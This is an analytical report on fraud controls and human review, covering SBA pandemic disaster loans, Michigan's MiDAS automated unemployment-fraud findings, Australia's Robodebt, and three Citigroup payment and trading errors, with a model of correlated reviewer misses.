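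The gap exists mostly because the inspector general counted loans with signs of fraud, while the SBA counted only those it still considered likely fraudulent after further review. The SBA argued that most warning signs turn out to be harmless.

The SBA had made the same argument in 2020, when it looked into the largest groups of loans in the inspectors' report. The internet address with the most loans (245) belonged to the WiFi network of a religious or cultural centre in Brooklyn. The other nine in the top ten belonged to law firms, accountants, other firms that prepare loan applications, and a bank branch that had helped its customers apply. Taxi, ride-hailing and food delivery drivers accounted for more than 82% of the loans with shared business addresses that the agency examined.

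These explanations are good for the loans they cover, but the largest groups are where one would most expect to find an accountant or a taxi company. The explanations show little about the many addresses with only three or four loans. SBA OIG replied that they did not change its findings, and that investigators had already seized more than $450 million from over 15,000 fraudulent loans.

The SBA also compared its estimate with repayments. By mid-2023, borrowers had made at least one payment on 74% of the loan portfolio. The agency expected this to reach 85.6% and attributed another 8.1% to ordinary business failure. That left 6.3%, or about $24 billion, as possible fraud.

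This check is useful because it doesn't require anyone to read the loan files, but it relies on a forecast, and a thief may make one payment to avoid attention. It suggests that the $136 billion figure is too high, because fraudsters could have received a third of the money only if many of them had started paying it back. The $28 billion figure is probably too low, because it includes only fraud that SBA reviewers recognised, and later inspections found that these reviewers had approved some very doubtful loans.

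### Bad loans that people approved

In 2021, batch approval was gone and loan officers were reading the files. To see whether the controls had improved, SBA OIG's *Follow-Up Inspection of SBA's Internal Controls* (2022) examined 40 loans paid in the first half of 2021. Congress had lifted the ban on tax records in December 2020, but the SBA did not fully require them until April 28, 2021. The inspectors found that 16 of the 30 loans approved before that date, and 4 of the 10 approved afterwards, should not have been approved.

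The inspectors had chosen these loans because their tax numbers looked too new for the businesses to have existed in January 2020. Such numbers appeared on only about 1% of the loans paid in the four months before the tax requirement, so the failure rate can't be applied to the other 99%. The inspectors concluded that controls worked better after April, but the difference between 4 failures in 10 later loans and 16 in 30 earlier ones could easily be chance. The IRS also had a backlog and often couldn't supply the records, so the later loans barely tested how well checking tax records works.

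Four loan files contained screenshots from loan officers' online searches showing that the business had started after the cutoff date, in one case nearly a year after. The SBA still approved all four loans. It also paid $500,000 to a business even though both tax records in the file read "tax return was not found" and nobody had noted a reason for the approval.

In another case, a man told the SBA that he had not applied for a loan and did not own a business. The loan officer declined the application because of a fraud alert on the credit report and other warning signs. A team lead reversed this correct decision and told the officer to collect more documents, including a Social Security card. The officer never got the card but approved the loan.

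These reviewers do not seem to have been short of time. The SBA office that took over the programme in July 2021 wrote that loan officers had previously been processing fewer than two applications a day. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent reading a file, but it is far below the 2020 rate of four decisions an hour.

GAO describes a similar failure from December 2021, when a fraudster used falsified documents to get $346,600 for a nonprofit organisation. The SBA had flagged the application for several reasons, including missing tax records, but staff cleared the flags after talking to the applicant and receiving more documents. A review like this is not an independent check, because the person under suspicion supplies the evidence.

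GAO also reports continuing problems with the automated checks. A 2024 inspection found $145.2 million in payments to potentially ineligible applicants who matched federal records of deaths, banned contractors or unpaid child support. The inspectors found no sign that the SBA's system had flagged the matches in their sample or that loan officers had tried to resolve them. Every year from 2020 to 2024, the SBA's outside auditor reported that the agency's controls did not adequately ensure that the money had gone to eligible borrowers.

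Even when the SBA recognised likely fraud, it often failed to give investigators what they needed. It sent the inspector general almost three million referrals from this programme. As of March 2025, the inspector general's officials considered about two million of them unusable because they were duplicates, contained errors or had too little information.

### What the missing reviewer cost

Nobody can say how much of the fraud a second reviewer would have stopped, because there is no comparison group of similar loans that two people reviewed. The SBA dropped the Rule of Two in the same spring that it lost access to tax records, began to rely on applicants' own statements, adopted new software and took on thousands of new staff. Applications also grew about 200-fold, and the publicity attracted criminals who had probably never heard of disaster loans before.

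Earlier audits of the old process had also found that the SBA made disaster loans without fully checking whether borrowers could repay, and sometimes lent to businesses that had suffered no loss from the disaster.

Losing access to tax records probably did more damage than losing the second reviewer. SBA officials told GAO that tax records had been their main protection against fraud. The records also provided independent evidence from the IRS, which a second employee reading the same application would not have had. The SBA could not use tax records to recheck the 2020 loans later because it had never asked those borrowers for permission.

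The clearest harm from dropping the second reviewer was fraud by employees. SBA OIG reports that the agency fired several for approving loans to themselves. A two-person rule guards against this, while software that checks applicants' details may not flag an employee's real name and bank account. SBA OIG does not give the amounts, which were probably small compared with fraud by outsiders.

A second reviewer would also have cost little compared with the sums at stake. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all 3.2 million approved applications would have taken 800,000 hours, or $40 million of staff time at $50 an hour. The average loan was about $53,000, so the reviewers would have covered their cost by preventing the loss of about 760 loans, or one in every 4,200. Even a tired reviewer with no tax records would probably have caught that many. This estimate leaves out the harm from delays and from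 wrongly rejecting honest applicants.

### Fast relief and the later programmes

Delaying loans did serious harm in the spring of 2020. By May, the US had lost 21 million private-sector jobs, and a restaurant that closes in June gains little from a loan that arrives in August. Turning away honest applicants also did harm, though less than falsely accusing people of benefit fraud, as some automated systems have done. SBA OIG acknowledged that the programme had quickly made billions of dollars available to businesses that needed it.

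Even so, loans took an average of 49 days from application to payment. Most of that was waiting, so another 15 minutes of reading would have added little if the SBA had enough reviewers. It would have needed about 1,200 people working full time from April to July. The disaster office grew by more than 5,500 employees and contractors in that time, but the SBA had to train them first, and they also had to handle 10.9 million phone calls.

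Speed was a better reason for light checks on the advance grants than on the loans. The grants were worth at most $10,000 each, businesses did not have to repay them, and the law called for payment within three days. A wrongly paid grant cost far less than a wrongly paid loan, and a grant could keep an honest business open while someone checked its loan application. The SBA could have paid the grants quickly and reviewed the loans more carefully, but it relied mainly on the same software to approve both.

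GAO found that the SBA did not have its full set of fraud controls for these loans until mid-2021, when it had already paid out about 55% of the money and approved 97% of the loans.

The SBA cites two programmes it launched in 2021 as proof that automated screening works when it is in place from the start. It estimates fraud at 0.75% of a $28.6 billion fund for restaurants and 0.33% of a $14.6 billion fund for theatres and other venues. These rates count only cases that the SBA itself referred as likely fraud. The disaster loans had a rate of about 7% by the same measure, so the improvement is large even if all three figures are too low.

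The two funds also differed in ways other than screening. They were far smaller, and it is harder to invent a theatre than a one-person business. The SBA could also check applicants against tax records. In the restaurant programme, it limited what applicants could change after applying, which made it harder to switch bank accounts.

People still reviewed a small share of the applications to the restaurant fund. The software flagged 9,000 of 118,000, and after reviewing these, SBA staff referred 720 awards worth $215 million to the inspector general.

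## Benefit fraud findings issued without a caseworker

While the SBA's fast approvals let fraud through, Michigan's unemployment agency punished people for fraud that most of them had not committed. From October 2013 to August 2015, its software issued tens of thousands of fraud findings, most without a caseworker looking at the file.

The state had reasons to want the software, which was called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Carr writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. Around that time, the state's auditor found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

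### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

People claiming unemployment benefits in Michigan report each week whether they worked, while employers report wages once a quarter. MiDAS compared the two, along with each side's account of why the job had ended. If something didn't match, it flagged the claim and sent a questionnaire to the claimant's online account. The claimant had ten days to reply.

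The bankruptcy lawyer Gerdes (2016), in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, reproduces the state auditor's description of this form. Its two questions were whether the claimant had intentionally given false information to get benefits, and why the claimant had felt entitled to them. Answering "yes" to the first question led to a fraud finding, but so could answering "no" and then ticking the wrong reason, such as needing the money.

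Not answering also counted as fraud. Many of the flagged claims were months or years old, and by then the claimants had found work and no longer checked their accounts. Of the 60 fraud findings the auditor examined, 46 concerned people who had not replied. The agency had not warned these people that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding, although its attempts to reach them met state and federal requirements.

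The agency then demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, so a $6,000 overpayment could become a $30,000 debt. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the debt went to collection. In *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (Michigan Public, 2015), Steve Gray, a law professor who represented claimants, said that some people first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

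Appealing on time didn't always prevent collection. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), Grant Bauserman promptly protested a demand for $19,910, but the agency seized his tax refund six months after the demand. Three months later, it reviewed what he had submitted, declared its findings void and returned the money.

### What caseworkers had done

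Before MiDAS, staff reviewed claimants' records, according to a 2015 memo to the US Department of Labor by Gray and the social work professor Luke Shaefer, which Gerdes also reproduces. Federal guidelines call for a back-and-forth with the employer and the worker, according to an expert in Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*. The agency returned to staff review in August 2015. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) says that trained staff now investigate and decide every fraud case and contact the claimant or employer if they need more information.

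Amanda Balma's employer laid her off from her job as a nursing assistant in early 2014 because she was pregnant and could no longer lift patients, and encouraged her to claim benefits. It hoped to rehire her, so it told the agency that she was on a leave of absence. Three months after her benefits ended, she received a demand for over $20,000 because of the mismatch between "laid off" and "leave of absence". A caseworker could probably have cleared this up in a few minutes by phoning the employer.

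A caseworker can also ask why two records differ. Michigan law defines fraud as an intentional misrepresentation, and a mismatch does not show intent. Northern Express describes a claimant whose part-time job paid every two weeks. She reported half of each paycheck as her weekly income, while her employer reported what she had earned in each week. The figures differed, and the software classified this as fraud.

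In other cases, the claimant had sent the right information but the software couldn't read it. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted Detroit Free Press investigation, describes a man who faxed his form to the agency. The fax went into a separate document system that MiDAS couldn't read, so MiDAS issued a fraud finding without it. A clerk with access to both systems could have opened the fax.

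### Averaging wages over a quarter

The agency itself created many of the mismatches. Employers reported wages by the quarter, so MiDAS often had no weekly figures to compare with a claimant's weekly reports. Instead, it divided the quarter's wages evenly among the weeks. According to the federal trial court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system "spread" income this way even if a claimant had truthfully reported earning nothing in some weeks.

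Suppose a carpenter earns $1,040 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter and then loses her job. For the other eight weeks she claims $300 a week in benefits and reports no earnings. Her employer reports $5,200 for the quarter. The software divides this by 13 weeks and gets $400 a week.

| Weeks of the quarter | Actual weekly earnings | Weekly earnings she reported | Weekly earnings after averaging |
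|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | $1,040 | None (not yet claiming) | $400 |
| 6 to 13 | $0 | $0 | $400 |

The carpenter and her employer both told the truth, but their records now differ for every week she claimed benefits. If $400 a week is too much to qualify, the software treats all $2,400 as overpaid. The fourfold penalty then adds $9,600, so she owes $12,000.

Averaging wages across a quarter works for people with steady jobs, but they don't claim unemployment benefits. It fails for the people the programme is meant to help, because anyone who loses a job partway through a quarter has both wages and weeks without work in that quarter.

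Something very similar happened to Kevin Grifka, an electrician who lost his job in February 2014. The system spread his earlier earnings over weeks when he was unemployed. The agency demanded more than $12,000 and took $9,000 from his tax refunds. Shaefer and Gray wrote in their memo that a human reviewing the file would have spotted the mistake, but the agency's later review gives reason to doubt this.

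### Findings with and without an investigator

In 2016 and 2017, the agency re-examined the fraud findings from this period, starting with those made by the computer alone. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of the 22,427 cases reviewed, or 93%, turned out not to be fraud. The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases that the computer had flagged with some staff involvement. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that the agency had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 47.5%.

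The final figures, in Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), were somewhat lower for both groups:

| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| First results | 93% of 22,427 reversed | 47.5% of 14,454 reversed |
| Final results | 85% of 40,195 reversed | 44% of 22,589 reversed |

The 93% figure is still quoted most often, but it comes from the first batch. If the final total includes all of that batch, the agency reversed only about 74% of the other computer-only findings. The final review excluded 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

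A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and those were often hard to get. This probably cleared some people who had hidden their earnings.

The agency also said that in most reversals, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. This is hard to reconcile with its own breakdown of the cases involving staff, where averaging was the reason for 72% of the reversals, because an average can't show that anyone was overpaid in a particular week.

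The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, but it can't show how much, because cases weren't assigned to the two groups at random. The cases that reached an investigator may have had stronger evidence from the start, which would have led to fewer reversals even if the investigators did nothing useful. They may equally have been more difficult, which would make the investigators look less effective than they were. The claimants probably differed too, since people who never replied could easily receive an automated fraud finding by default.

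The reversal rate also leaves out everyone an investigator cleared before a finding. Suppose the software flags 100 people, of whom 20 committed fraud. If it penalises all of them, 80 people are wrongly accused and the reversal rate should be 80%. Now suppose an investigator clears 60 of the honest people and penalises the other 40 people, half of whom are honest. The reversal rate should fall only to 50%, but the number of people wrongly accused falls from 80 to 20. Michigan's investigators may have helped this much or hardly at all, and we can't tell which without knowing how many flagged people they cleared.

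Of the investigators' first 14,454 findings, 6,872 were reversed, and 72% of those reversals, or about 4,950, involved averaged wages. Excluding those cases, about 1,920 of 9,500 findings were reversed, or 20%. Most of these other reversals came from information that the agency later obtained from the claimant or that arrived after the decision.

So the staff often applied the same faulty rule as the software. An investigator who opens the carpenter's file, sees $400 a week in earnings and confirms that she reported nothing has checked the arithmetic but not whether the accusation is true. An independent check would require a pay stub or the employer's weekly figures. In 2015, Gray said that restoring some human involvement could help, but that the core problem was the system's presumption of fraud.

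A Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), describes changes that address both the rule and the missing staff. Under the agreement, the agency must obtain wage records that let it match wages to a particular week. It must also send fraud findings by post as well as email, and wait for an appeal to finish before collecting the money.

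### Who pays for a false accusation

Contacting the claimant mostly prevents losses to the claimant rather than to the agency. If the agency counts only its own money, clearing an innocent person looks like a cost, because the agency pays for the caseworker's time and the state collects no penalty.

Michigan's rules made this worse, because a 2011 law let the agency keep part of what it collected in fraud cases. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the agency's penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. As a result, false findings didn't show up as a problem in the agency's finances, though none of this proves that anyone wanted them.

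The agency had warnings from the judges who heard appeals. As early as April 2014, one threw out a fraud finding that he attributed to a "glitch" in MiDAS, after the agency's representative conceded that the claimant had committed no fraud. The state auditor found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings appealed between October 2013 and March 2015. People who appeal tend to have better cases than those who don't, but such a low rate should still have led the agency to stop and investigate, and it kept issuing automatic findings until August 2015.

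These appeals protected the people who reached a judge but did little for anyone else, because each decision corrected one case and left the software unchanged. Prosecutors also brought criminal cases, and the state later dropped charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017).

Returning decisions to staff did not make the agency reliable. In the year to September 2016, when staff were again deciding all fraud cases, judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. That figure covers all kinds of cases, including disputes over eligibility, so it can't be compared directly with the 8%.

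### Robodebt

Australia made the same mistake with averages on a larger scale. In 2015 its Department of Human Services began a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the final report of a public inquiry, the scheme relied heavily on income averaging and did not produce accurate results.

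Robodebt left out the manual step of getting other evidence of what a person had earned while receiving benefits, and used an average instead. In the preface to the royal commission's report, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging "without other evidence" a patently unreliable way to determine entitlement. People who disputed the average had to answer the department's letters. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some couldn't, because of disability or distress.

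Robodebt averaged income over up to a year, which is worse than averaging over a quarter because income has more time to change. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the data for the commission, reports in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that 75% of those affected received either unemployment benefits or a payment for young people. Students were especially exposed because Australia's tax year, which starts in July, doesn't match its academic year. A student who earns A$13,000 in a summer job and nothing during term appears to earn A$500 every fortnight, including those when the student truthfully reported no income.

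The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The government has since scrapped or repaid most of the debts, according to Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. As in Michigan, the problem was found on appeal. A tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the department continued to use the method.

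Staff could also mark a person as vulnerable, which was supposed to exclude them from the scheme or get them extra help, but these marks often lapsed. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended abolishing automatic expiry and requiring staff to engage with the person before removing a mark. A human check is sensible here because the department's records can't show whether someone has recovered from an illness.

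### The settlement and the next system

By 2019, Michigan had refunded more than $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). The refunds only returned money that the state should not have taken, and did not cover the bankruptcies, repossessed cars and lost homes that Carr describes. In January 2024, a Michigan court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people.

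Having caseworkers spend an hour on each of the 40,195 computer-only findings, at $50 an hour, would have cost about $2 million, a tenth of the settlement. How much this saved would have depended on what the caseworkers checked, since confirming averaged wages would have prevented little.

Michigan Advance's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the state's health department has begun using an AI tool, built on Google's Vertex AI, to read cases in another benefits programme, food assistance. Staff can manually review relatively few cases for payment errors. The department plans to have the tool scan every case before payment and direct staff to those most likely to contain an error. The tool flags discrepancies, and the department says eligibility staff remain responsible for all case decisions.

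This is much better than the MiDAS design, and it adds a check to cases that nobody was rereading. But staff also had a part in the 22,589 Michigan findings, and 44% of those were wrong. Michele Gilman, a law professor quoted in the article, warns that reviewers need to know the limits of AI systems so that they don't defer to the systems too much. It would help more to require staff to contact the household and get new evidence before they cut benefits because of a flag.

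Some of the old confusion between error and fraud also remains. The department's chief operating officer first told legislators that the tool would find the cases most likely to contain payment errors, then said it would find those "most likely for fraud". Most errors on benefit forms are honest mistakes, and MiDAS caused harm by treating them as fraud.

The financial incentive is again lopsided. A new federal law makes states pay part of the cost of food assistance based on their payment error rate, and wrongly rejecting an applicant doesn't count as an error. A tool that reads every case could also look for families the state has wrongly turned away, but finding them wouldn't lower Michigan's error rate.

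## Three payment and trading errors at Citigroup

Michigan's investigators often repeated the software's mistake because they worked from the same averaged wages. In three incidents between 2020 and 2024, staff at the US bank Citigroup approved far larger amounts than they intended, partly for a similar reason. Courts, regulators and journalists have reconstructed each incident, so we can compare the checks that missed the error with those that caught it.

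### The Revlon payment

Citigroup's main banking unit, Citibank, administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. In August 2020 some lenders were exchanging their share of this loan for a share of a newer one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the $7.8 million in interest they had earned so far. Revlon was not repaying the principal of roughly $894 million, which wasn't due until 2023.

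*Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management* (2022), an opinion of the Second Circuit federal appeals court, explains how the principal went out anyway. The easiest way to make this payment in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Flexcube would then wire the principal to the lenders by default unless staff redirected it to a "wash account", which keeps the money inside the bank.

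According to Citibank's manual, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, named PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. They filled in only PRINCIPAL.

The bank's "six-eye" procedure required three people to approve the payment. The maker typed it in, the checker verified it, and a senior manager in Delaware gave the final approval. The maker and the checker worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor. All three believed that filling in the PRINCIPAL field was enough.

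The checker therefore saw the wash account where he expected it. He told the manager by email that the principal was going to the wash account, and the manager agreed. When the checker went to release the payment, Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but not how much. He expected the interest to leave the bank, so the warning was consistent with a correct payment, and he continued.

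Citibank sent the lenders about $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money, and discovered the mistake the next day. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough to cover the interest, so the outgoing payment was about 115 times the incoming one. Comparing the two amounts would have exposed the mistake earlier, and software or a person who had never seen Flexcube could have done that.

Some lenders returned roughly $385 million, according to Fox Business' *Judge lets Revlon lenders keep Citi’s botched $500M payment*. Others kept about $504 million. They had good reason to keep the money, because Revlon was close to collapse and the loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value. At those prices, $504 million of the loan was worth only $100 million to $150 million.

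In 2021 a trial judge let the lenders keep the money under a New York rule that protects creditors who receive a mistaken payment of a real debt. The Second Circuit overturned the ruling in September 2022 because the loan was not yet due and the lenders had notice of the mistake. Bloomberg's *Citigroup’s $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank’s Victory* reports that the case ended after the last of the lenders agreed to pay the money back. According to Banking Dive, Citibank passed certain interest and principal payments back to the lenders who had returned the money, as part of the settlement.

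Citibank recovered the principal, but it took more than two years. The error also led to a $400 million fine from a US bank regulator, according to *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025).

### Why a second approver may add little

If two people check the same payments and each misses 10% of the errors, both will miss 1% of them (10% × 10%), provided their misses are unrelated. Most people presumably expect this when they ask for a second signature.

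But the two may tend to miss the same errors. The correlation c measures this. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same ones. To derive the formula, give each checker a score of 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Each score has a variance of m(1 − m), and the covariance of the two scores is the share that both miss, minus m². The correlation is the covariance divided by the variance, so

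**share both miss = m² + c × m(1 − m)**

For 1,000 errors and a miss rate of 10%, this gives:

| Correlation | Share both miss | Missed by the first checker | Of those, caught by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 100 | 45 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 0 |

Two reviewers' misses can be highly correlated without laziness or collusion. Suppose nine errors in ten are obvious on the screen and the tenth doesn't show there at all. Two careful people will both miss the same 10% of errors, even if they work in different countries and never speak.

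If three checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, all three will miss the same error only once in 1,000 errors. In the Revlon error, the checkers' misses were closely related. Anyone who thought that one field was enough would have approved the payment, so a fourth or fifth approver with the same training would not have caught the error.

Adding a second approver can let more errors through if each person relaxes because the other is also checking. In a hypothetical case, one careful person working alone misses 10% of errors. If two approvers each miss 20%, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, then 12% of errors get past both. Hospitals that require two nurses to check a medicine face the same problem.

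The formula covers only honest mistakes. A second approver helps against theft by employees, such as the loans that SBA staff approved for themselves, even when that approver sees the same screen as the first.

### A $444 billion basket of shares

On the morning of May 2, 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. A tool for building such baskets was down, so the trader entered the order directly into the order system. The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth about $7,684. This created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

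Two UK regulators investigated the company and fined it a combined £61.6 million: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms. Each issued a *Final Notice* (2024).

The trader checked the size of the order before sending it. One field on the screen normally showed the basket's value, which the system calculated by multiplying the units by the index price. That morning the price feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader was expecting 58 million and carried on, although other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

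At 8:56 a pop-up appeared with 711 warnings about the order, mostly from soft blocks and some from hard blocks. A hard block stops an action and the user cannot override it, while a soft block is a warning the user can dismiss. The pop-up showed 18 lines at a time, so reading the whole list required scrolling through another 39 screens. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and chose to override them without scrolling down.

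The soft block most relevant to the mistake applied to baskets worth more than $100 million in total. But its warning was at the bottom of the list, and without price data it read only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found". "Wave notional" means the total value of the basket.

The system then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and asked for a final confirmation. The trader clicked "OK". Poor design doesn't fully explain this, because the displayed value was about 3,400 times too large. Habit probably played a part. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had said that the limit pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. People learn to dismiss a warning that often appears when nothing is wrong. This approval fatigue also affects people who supervise AI agents.

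### What stopped the sale

The FCA traces the orders through the company's systems:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the automated trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by that system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for sale | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended while the sale was under way | 242 | $163 billion |
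| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The FCA says in its press release that the company's controls blocked $255 billion. That figure is the sum of the $248 billion that the hard blocks stopped and the $7 billion that the trading system didn't accept. The $7 billion was partly luck, because those orders failed over missing data and markets closed for the holiday.

The two notices also seem to differ on the hard blocks. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 hard-block alerts and the FCA counts 58 blocked orders, probably because some orders broke two limits at once. The last two rows of the table add up to $1.4 billion less than the row above them. This is also the amount the company sold, but the match could be a coincidence of rounding.

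The company sold only $1.4 billion because the trading algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the whole day, which gave the trader time to cancel the order. When the trader cancelled it after 14 minutes, the algorithm had sold less than 1% of what it had accepted. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and the company lost $48 million.

The hard blocks let $196 billion through because they only limited individual orders, to $2 billion or 200 million shares each. The average order in the basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most passed. The London desk had no hard limit on the whole basket, though the New York desk had used one since 2013. In 2022 the New York limit was $4 billion, less than a hundredth of the mistaken basket. The FCA writes that such a limit would have prevented the incident. The London desk added one 11 days after the incident.

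A hard limit can't catch every error, because it has to be higher than the largest legitimate trade. The client trade that the trader was hedging was worth more than $1 billion. If a trader means to sell $58 million and enters $580 million, the order would still pass a $4 billion limit, and only the soft blocks or the trader's own attention could catch the mistake.

Limits also become less useful if nobody maintains them. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff loosened a control that suspended sales of a stock after a large price move, raising the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed the new setting until after the 2022 incident. In another system, traders changed a limit on trade size about 985 times in roughly a year without the required approval, which they didn't know they needed.

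The Prudential Regulation Authority also describes what happened when the same company removed checks that seemed redundant. In January 2021 the business asked its technology team to switch off risk checks in one system because another system already performed them. Because of a software bug, this also switched off a control against duplicate orders. That May, the system began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for the same stock and generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem first. The company's monitoring staff got no alert because the control that would have sent it was off. The company was probably right that the original checks were duplicates, but it didn't find out what else depended on them.

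### The monitors and the risk screen

Both regulators criticised the pop-up, which mixed hard and soft blocks in one list and let traders dismiss every soft block without reading it. Internal auditors had reported in 2020 that nobody in the European business was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks. A log of these overrides could have shown whether traders ever acted on the warnings.

Like the pop-up, the people watching the trades failed to stop the error. As the basket entered the trading system, it produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The team that normally watched for these was on leave, and one of its positions had been vacant for a year. The team covering for it was busy with clients asking why the market was falling. Its staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out, but didn't act on alerts that could have led them to the trader.

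Another team monitored for disorderly markets, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it should have received. The team emailed the covering team 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake by accident. At 9:07 the trader opened a separate risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. It showed the desk $800 million short, when it should have shown that the desk held about $1.1 billion more in shares than it had sold. The short position was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order system, saw the mistake and cancelled the order after several attempts.

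This check was incidental, since the trader was looking for someone else's mistake. The same trader had approved the basket 11 minutes earlier, so the risk system must have made the error visible. It showed the desk's actual positions, while the order screen and the pop-ups showed only what the trader had entered.

### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025), in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, reconstruct what happened from an internal description of the error and from people familiar with it.

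In mid-March, a check for possible sanctions violations had stopped four payments totalling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on this screen already contained 15 zeros, and the employee didn't delete them as required.

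A second employee assigned to check the transaction also missed the error, and the bank processed the credit the next business day. Ninety minutes after it posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and traced it to this payment. The bank reversed the credit several hours later.

This case is harder to explain than Revlon because the amount itself was absurd, whereas the Revlon approvers saw nothing that showed how much money would leave the bank. The checker may have glanced at the payment without reading the number, or the screen may have displayed it badly. Gandel and Franklin report that the interface was cumbersome, but do not say what the checker saw.

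No money left the bank. Lake reports that Citigroup told Fortune "a payment of this size could not actually have been executed" and that its preventative controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. This is believable for $81 trillion, which is more than one and a half times the value of all the companies in the S&P 500 share index, but less reassuring for ordinary amounts. If the employee had credited $28,000 instead of $280, no control would have rejected the payment as impossible, and the third employee might not have noticed a change in the balances.

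Citigroup said the incident underscored its efforts to eliminate manual processes and automate controls. Its chief executive, Jane Fraser, had drawn a similar lesson from the Revlon payment, according to American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case*. Automating data entry is sensible, since software that transfers the original payment instruction doesn't leave 15 zeros in a field. But a person found the error, so the case doesn't support removing the people who review balances. The manual entry was also a workaround for an automated system that had failed to complete a payment the bank had already cleared.

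### The errors that approvers caught

The approvers at Citigroup missed the errors when they looked at the payment or order as entered. The checks that worked used something else, such as a fixed limit, the desk's positions or the account balances. But separate evidence isn't enough, because the monitoring teams had alerts from another system and still missed the error.

All three errors also happened outside the normal routine. Staff entered the Revlon interest as a full repayment, the trader was working without one tool and a price feed, and the $280 payment went through a back-up screen. In each case the software also supplied a misleading default: a wire transfer, a price of −1, or 15 zeros. A bank can list such workarounds in advance and require a check against separate evidence whenever someone uses one. Workarounds are rare, so these checks would add little work.

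The three incidents can't show how often approvers fail, because the public rarely hears about the errors they catch. Suppose staff at a bank mistype 10,000 payments a year. Checkers catch 9,900 of them, later reviews catch 99 more, and one becomes a news story. Readers would learn only about the checker who failed, even though the bank's checkers stopped 99% of the errors. The public also rarely hears about errors that hard blocks stop. A $4 billion limit on baskets in London would have cancelled the order within seconds, and regulators would probably never have written about it.

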